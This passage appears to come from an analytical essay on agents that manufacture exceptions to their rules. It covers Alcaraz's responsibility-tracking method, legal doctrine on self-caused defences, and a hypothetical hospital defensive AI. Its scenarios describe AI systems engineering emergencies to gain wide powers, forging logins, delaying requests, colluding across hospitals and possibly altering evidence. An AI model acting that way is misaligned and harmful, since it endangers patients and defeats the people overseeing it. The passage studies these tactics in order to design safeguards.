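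Alcaraz describes a version of Pac-Man by Neufeld and colleagues in which the agent may not eat ghosts, except to protect itself when it is next to an orange one. Eating ghosts still earns points, so the agent gains by seeking out orange ghosts to trigger the exception.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a ghost is worth 10 points, the punishment for breaking the rule is 50, and walking to an orange ghost takes time worth 3 points. Eating a ghost in the open scores 10 − 50 = −40, leaving it alone scores 0, and walking to an orange ghost and eating it scores 10 − 3 = 7. Raising the punishment to 5,000 would not change the last score, because the agent never breaks the rule.

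The thesis gives two examples closer to everyday infrastructure. One agent manages energy use and may buy from the national grid only if it got less than its optimal amount from a shared pool. It deliberately takes slightly too little from the pool, buys the cheap energy it is now entitled to, and stores it until prices rise. The other agent drives a tram that may exceed the speed limit only when it is behind schedule. It waits at a stop to pick up more passengers, then speeds to make up the time. This agent resembles the defensive system that leaves the infected pharmacy laptop connected, since both trigger the exception by waiting.

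### Making the agent answer for its exceptions

Alcaraz's remedy gives the agent more to learn than the reward for each action. For each rule, it also learns whether an action is likely to lead to an exception, and whether it is likely to end with the agent doing what the rule normally forbids. Let D be −1 while an exception applies and 0 otherwise, and let C be −1 when the agent does the normally forbidden thing and 0 otherwise. The agent commits a violation when

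min(0, C − D) = −1

Eating a ghost in the open gives −1 − 0 = −1, which is a violation, but eating one beside an orange ghost gives −1 + 1 = 0, which is not.

The next step is to decide who caused the exception. Let Q_D(s, a) be the agent's forecast of D if it takes action a in situation s. The forecast is 0 if the agent expects the rule to stay in force and −1 if it expects an exception. The agent is responsible for the exception if some other available action x had a better forecast:

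Q_D(s, x) > Q_D(s, a)

An exception can last for many steps, so adding up the −1s would make an agent that took a longer route look more responsible. The forecast therefore uses the lowest value along the route instead of the total. Once the agent is responsible, the method keeps a record of that for the rest of the run.

Finally, the agent ranks its aims, first keeping only the actions that best avoid violations. From those, it keeps the ones that best avoid using exceptions it caused. It compares rewards only among the actions that remain, so no number of points can make up for using an exception it caused. Pac-Man won't eat the orange ghost if he could have stayed away from it, but he may eat it if the ghost corners him and no move would have made this less likely.

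The second rank counts only the use of a self-made exception, not its creation. This does little harm in Pac-Man, where the agent creates the exception by walking across a maze. In the hospital, creating the exception means letting in a ransomware gang, and only the system's ordinary score would discourage that.

### Three versions and six tests

Alcaraz calls the version with these three ranks Lex. Lex-C adds two ranks just above reward, so that the agent first tries to reach its goals and then prefers to reach them without using any exception, even one that somebody else caused. Lex-O also lets the agent use some exceptions it caused itself. The agent may later use such an exception if it was taking the best route to a legitimate goal and could have completed that route without the exception.

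The thesis tests these versions on six small cases, together with an agent that only maximises reward:

| Case | Behaviour the designer wants | Reward only | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Car, blocked road, no detour | Drive on the pavement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Car, blocked road, detour | Take the detour | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Energy agent | Take the optimal amount and buy none | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
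| 4. Energy agent that can share with neighbours | Share, then buy | No | No | No | Yes |
| 5. Tram | Leave on time and keep to the limit | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6. Tram at a busy stop | Wait, keep to the limit, shorten the next stop | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The reward-only agent gets one case right, Lex four, Lex-C five and Lex-O all six. The reward-only agent is a weak baseline, because in cases 3, 4 and 6 it breaks the rule and so has no need for an exception. An agent that avoids violations but ignores responsibility would have been a better comparison, because it has a reason to manufacture exceptions. The cases are also simple. Each has only a few states, and the result of every action is certain. Alcaraz notes that the right route may differ when results are uncertain, and that no existing method guarantees an agent free of norm avoidance.

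Case 4 is debatable. The agent gives some energy to its neighbours, which leaves it short and entitles it to buy more. Alcaraz thinks the agent should both share and buy, but says that anyone who disagrees could use Lex-C, which would get every case right by their standard. Lex-O's forgiveness depends on whether sharing served a legitimate goal, not on whether that goal was the agent's reason for sharing. This is a weakness, because an agent could share its energy in order to buy more and still be forgiven. In the hospital, the careless firewall change might qualify for forgiveness if it was also the best way to give a supplier remote access. Alcaraz suggests studying agents' intentions directly as a next step.

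### The same definition in a hospital

The definition works as intended for the hospital system, where the rule is to stay inside the hospitals' network and the exception is a declared severe attack. Suppose the firewall change raises the chance of an attack from 10% to 20%. Leaving the firewall alone would have made the exception less likely, so the system counts as responsible and won't use the wide powers afterwards. If a mild incident were enough for a declaration, causing one would now lower the system's score from 100 to 85 instead of raising it to 120.

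But the definition also covers far too much. The system could make an outside attack almost impossible by disconnecting every hospital from the internet, so whenever it leaves them connected, it has passed over an action that would have made the exception less likely. Because the definition ignores the harm that disconnecting them would do, the system would count as responsible for practically every attack and would never use its emergency powers.

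The definition doesn't require the system's choice to have contributed to the attack either. Suppose the system postpones a printer update, and a gang then gets in with a stolen password. The update would have slightly lowered the overall chance of an attack, so under the definition the system is responsible for this attack, even though the update couldn't have stopped it.

Reports cause a different problem, because the hospital has to decide whether the exception is a real attack or the officer's declaration. If it is a real attack, a system that forges logins isn't responsible, because it hasn't made an attack more likely. If it is the declaration, the forger is responsible, but so is a system that truthfully reports a real attack, because staying silent would have made the declaration less likely. The honest system could raise the alarm but would then refuse to use the powers it had asked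 for. To avoid this, the hospital would have to compare each report with an accurate one instead of with silence, which requires knowing what really happened.

Alcaraz leaves out agents that lie about their intentions, arguing that an agent built in one of these ways couldn't do so in practice. This argument doesn't rule out lies about the network, and it applies only to agents built in these ways. If a hospital buys a defensive system based on a language model, its investigators can't inspect a forecast Q_D or rely on a fixed ranking of aims, so they would have to judge responsibility from outside the system, as a court does.

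### Fires, firebreaks and the law

*Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense* (Robinson, 1985) considers a camper whose vehicle has a defective muffler. The muffler starts a forest fire that threatens a town, and the camper burns a field to make a firebreak. Burning the field would normally be arson, but the law generally allows a smaller harm that prevents a larger one.

American states disagreed about whether the camper should keep this defence. Colorado's statute denied it to anyone whose conduct had helped create the situation, and didn't mention fault. This is close to Alcaraz's definition. Robinson objects that a person who causes a danger blamelessly deserves no more blame than a bystander. Other states made the defence depend on whether the person was at fault. Robinson finds this unclear, because the fault could concern the muffler, the fire, the threat to the town or the need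 for a firebreak. A hospital would also have to decide which kind of fault matters if a system knew its firewall change was careless but didn't foresee an attack.

The Model Penal Code, a 1962 model statute that several states have copied, matches the punishment to the fault. Under section 3.02(2), someone who negligently creates the need to choose between two harms loses the defence only for crimes that require no more than negligence, and a similar rule applies to recklessness. The careless camper could therefore be guilty of negligent burning but not of intentional arson. Robinson points out that the section doesn't mention people who create the situation on purpose. Read literally, it lets a deliberate fire-starter keep a defence that the careless camper partly loses. Alexander interprets the Code more favourably in *Causing the Conditions of One's Defense* (2012) and thinks it comes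 close to the right answer.

International law has a stricter rule for governments. Article 25 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility lets a state plead necessity if breaking an obligation is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril. Paragraph 2(b) removes the plea if the state "has contributed to the situation of necessity". The wording doesn't require fault or set a minimum contribution. A literal reading would deny the hospital system the permission because of one late update.

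Robinson would judge causing an emergency separately from responding to it. Suppose an arsonist starts a forest fire so that he will have an excuse to burn his enemy's farm as a firebreak. Burning the farm is still lawful, because by then the town needs a firebreak, whoever started the fire. But the arsonist is guilty of intentionally destroying the farm because of what he did and intended when he lit the forest. If he had only been aware of a risk that somebody would have to burn the farm, he would be guilty of destroying it recklessly.

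Alexander likewise holds that a person can be culpable at the earlier moment and blameless at the later one. According to Christopher's *Exculpation as Inculpation* (2017), most criminal law theorists favour allowing a contrived defence and punishing the defendant for contriving it, but the law mostly bars the defence.

### Refusing help in a real emergency

Robinson would keep the defence mainly because the town needs anyone who can make a firebreak once the forest is burning, and an arsonist with no defence has less reason to help. The same reasoning is the main objection to denying the permission, since patients need protection from a ransomware gang even if their own defensive system let it in. On the invented scores used throughout, refusing the permission in a severe emergency lowers the result from 80 to 40.

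The hospital would also have to establish the cause while the attack was under way. Suppose a mild incident is certain to bring a declaration unless investigators find in time that the system caused it, which they do with probability r. The system then expects

(1 − r) × 120 + r × 85 = 120 − 35r

This is less than the 100 for a quiet day only if r is above about 57%. That rate seems very hard to reach in the few minutes before the system needs its powers, especially when the cause was an approved change with a routine explanation.

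Denying the permission is even less effective against a system that ignores damage. If investigators catch the system, it still scores 100, the same as on a day with no emergency. If the attempt itself doesn't lower its score, causing an emergency is worthwhile at any detection rate below 100%.

Mistakes in the other direction harm patients. If investigators wrongly blame the system for one in five of the severe attacks that outsiders cause, the hospitals lose an average of 0.2 × 40 = 8 points of protection per such attack. A criminal gang that knew about the rule could also plant evidence that the defensive system had opened the firewall, and the hospital would then deny the system its emergency permission.

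Robinson's approach avoids some of these problems because investigators can take weeks. If the system keeps its powers, causing a mild incident gains it 20 points. If a slow investigation identifies the cause 80% of the time, a penalty of more than 25 points is enough to outweigh that gain, since 0.8 × 25 = 20.

The comparison with the arsonist fails in one important way, though, because he gets to burn only one farm, in public, and a court can deal with him afterwards. A system that manufactures an attack gets broad powers outside the network, perhaps including the ability to alter the evidence against it, and it has just shown that it will harm patients to get them. Letting it use those powers because the attack is real might protect the hospitals during the attack but leave them much less safe afterwards.

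### Giving the powers to somebody else

A hospital can choose who responds to an emergency more easily than people facing a forest fire can choose who makes the firebreak. If it suspects its defensive system of causing the emergency, it could give the emergency powers to its staff or to a second defensive system instead, and patients would still get help. The hospital could act on a fairly weak suspicion, because the only harm from a mistake would be that the replacement might be less skilled.

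Transferring the powers to a substitute doesn't necessarily remove the incentive. The hospital system's goal is to keep its machines working, whoever disables the attackers' servers. If the substitute uses the powers equally well, a mild incident still leads to a score of 120. The transfer fully removes the incentive only for a system that values having the powers itself.

In a mild incident, where the score under ordinary limits is 85, the hospital could allow the substitute only to repair the damage from that incident. If the repairs bring the score up to 97, the first system still ends up below the 100 it would have had on a quiet day. It would gain only if the substitute went further, for example by disabling servers that the gang would have used next month. In a severe emergency, the hospital could let the substitute use the full powers, because even then the score would reach only 80.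 This reasoning depends on the assumption that the first system gives full weight to the damage.

Robinson's rule covers this problem in principle, because the arsonist is responsible for the burned farm even if other people burn it. The hospital could similarly penalise the first system for causing the emergency, whoever used the powers. The second rank in Alcaraz's method would not do this, because it counts only what the agent itself does under the exception.

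The substitute also has to be ready and sufficiently different from the system it replaces. Staff may be too slow for an attack that takes five minutes. A second copy of the same system would be fast, but it would have the same goals and might have the same reason to let incidents grow. Alcaraz warns that agents could cooperate to suspend the rules that bind each other. Two hospitals' systems might do this without either causing its own emergency. One could leave a shared connection open so that a gang could reach the second hospital, and the second hospital's system could later do the same for the first.

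### Delays and shared causes

Most of the difficult cases would probably involve something the system failed to do. The mathematical definition covers these cases easily because it counts waiting as an action. The system that files the pharmacy request as low priority is responsible, since a prompt request would have made an emergency less likely.

The law also punishes some omissions. Robinson discusses a man with epilepsy who doesn't take his medicine and injures two people during a seizure in a lift. He would be guilty of reckless assault if he knew, when he skipped the medicine, that he might hurt somebody. A defensive system has a clearer duty to act than most people do, because preventing attacks is its job. But no system can take every precaution, so the hospital needs a standard that accounts for the burden of taking them.

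One option is to hold the system responsible only if it skipped a precaution that would, on average, have prevented more damage than it caused. Under ordinary limits, a severe emergency lowers the score by 60 points. An urgent update that lowers the score by 1 point and cuts the chance of such an emergency from 10% to 1% prevents an average of 0.09 × 60 = 5.4 points of damage, so a system that skips it is responsible. Disconnecting the hospitals from the internet might lower the score by 50 points and could prevent at most 6 points of damage, so the system is free to leave them connected. This is roughly what negligence means for people, and it avoids the worst result of Alcaraz's definition. Somebody other than the system would have to estimate the losses and probabilities, because otherwise the system could excuse itself by exaggerating the harm a precaution would do.

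Several parties usually contribute to an attack. In the pharmacy case, they were the criminals, the system and the staff who left its request unread. A rule that denies the permission whenever the system contributed would punish the system for mistakes made by staff, but the rule would rarely apply if it required the system to be the sole cause.

A penalty can be divided more finely than a permission. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the delay raises the chance of a declared incident from 10% to 60%. If an incident follows, the chance that it would not have happened without the delay is (60 − 10) / 60, or five in six. The hospital could therefore impose five-sixths of the full penalty P. Before the system decides whether to delay, its expected penalty is

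0.6 × 5/6 × P = 0.5 × P

The delay's expected gain is 0.5 × 20 = 10 points, so any full penalty above 20 deters it. The same threshold applies whether the delay adds 5 or 50 percentage points to the chance of an incident, because the expected gain and the expected penalty rise in proportion. A system that acted promptly would receive no penalty, even if an attack followed.

The hard part is finding out what would have happened otherwise. Robinson admits that his rule raises difficult problems of proof, since it depends on what someone was thinking at an earlier time. Unlike a court, a hospital can run copies of the system through the same Friday evening hundreds of times, with and without the wide powers at stake, much as in the experiment proposed earlier. Even if the copies delayed more often when the powers were at stake, investigators would still have to guess how the criminals would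 have responded to a request made without delay.
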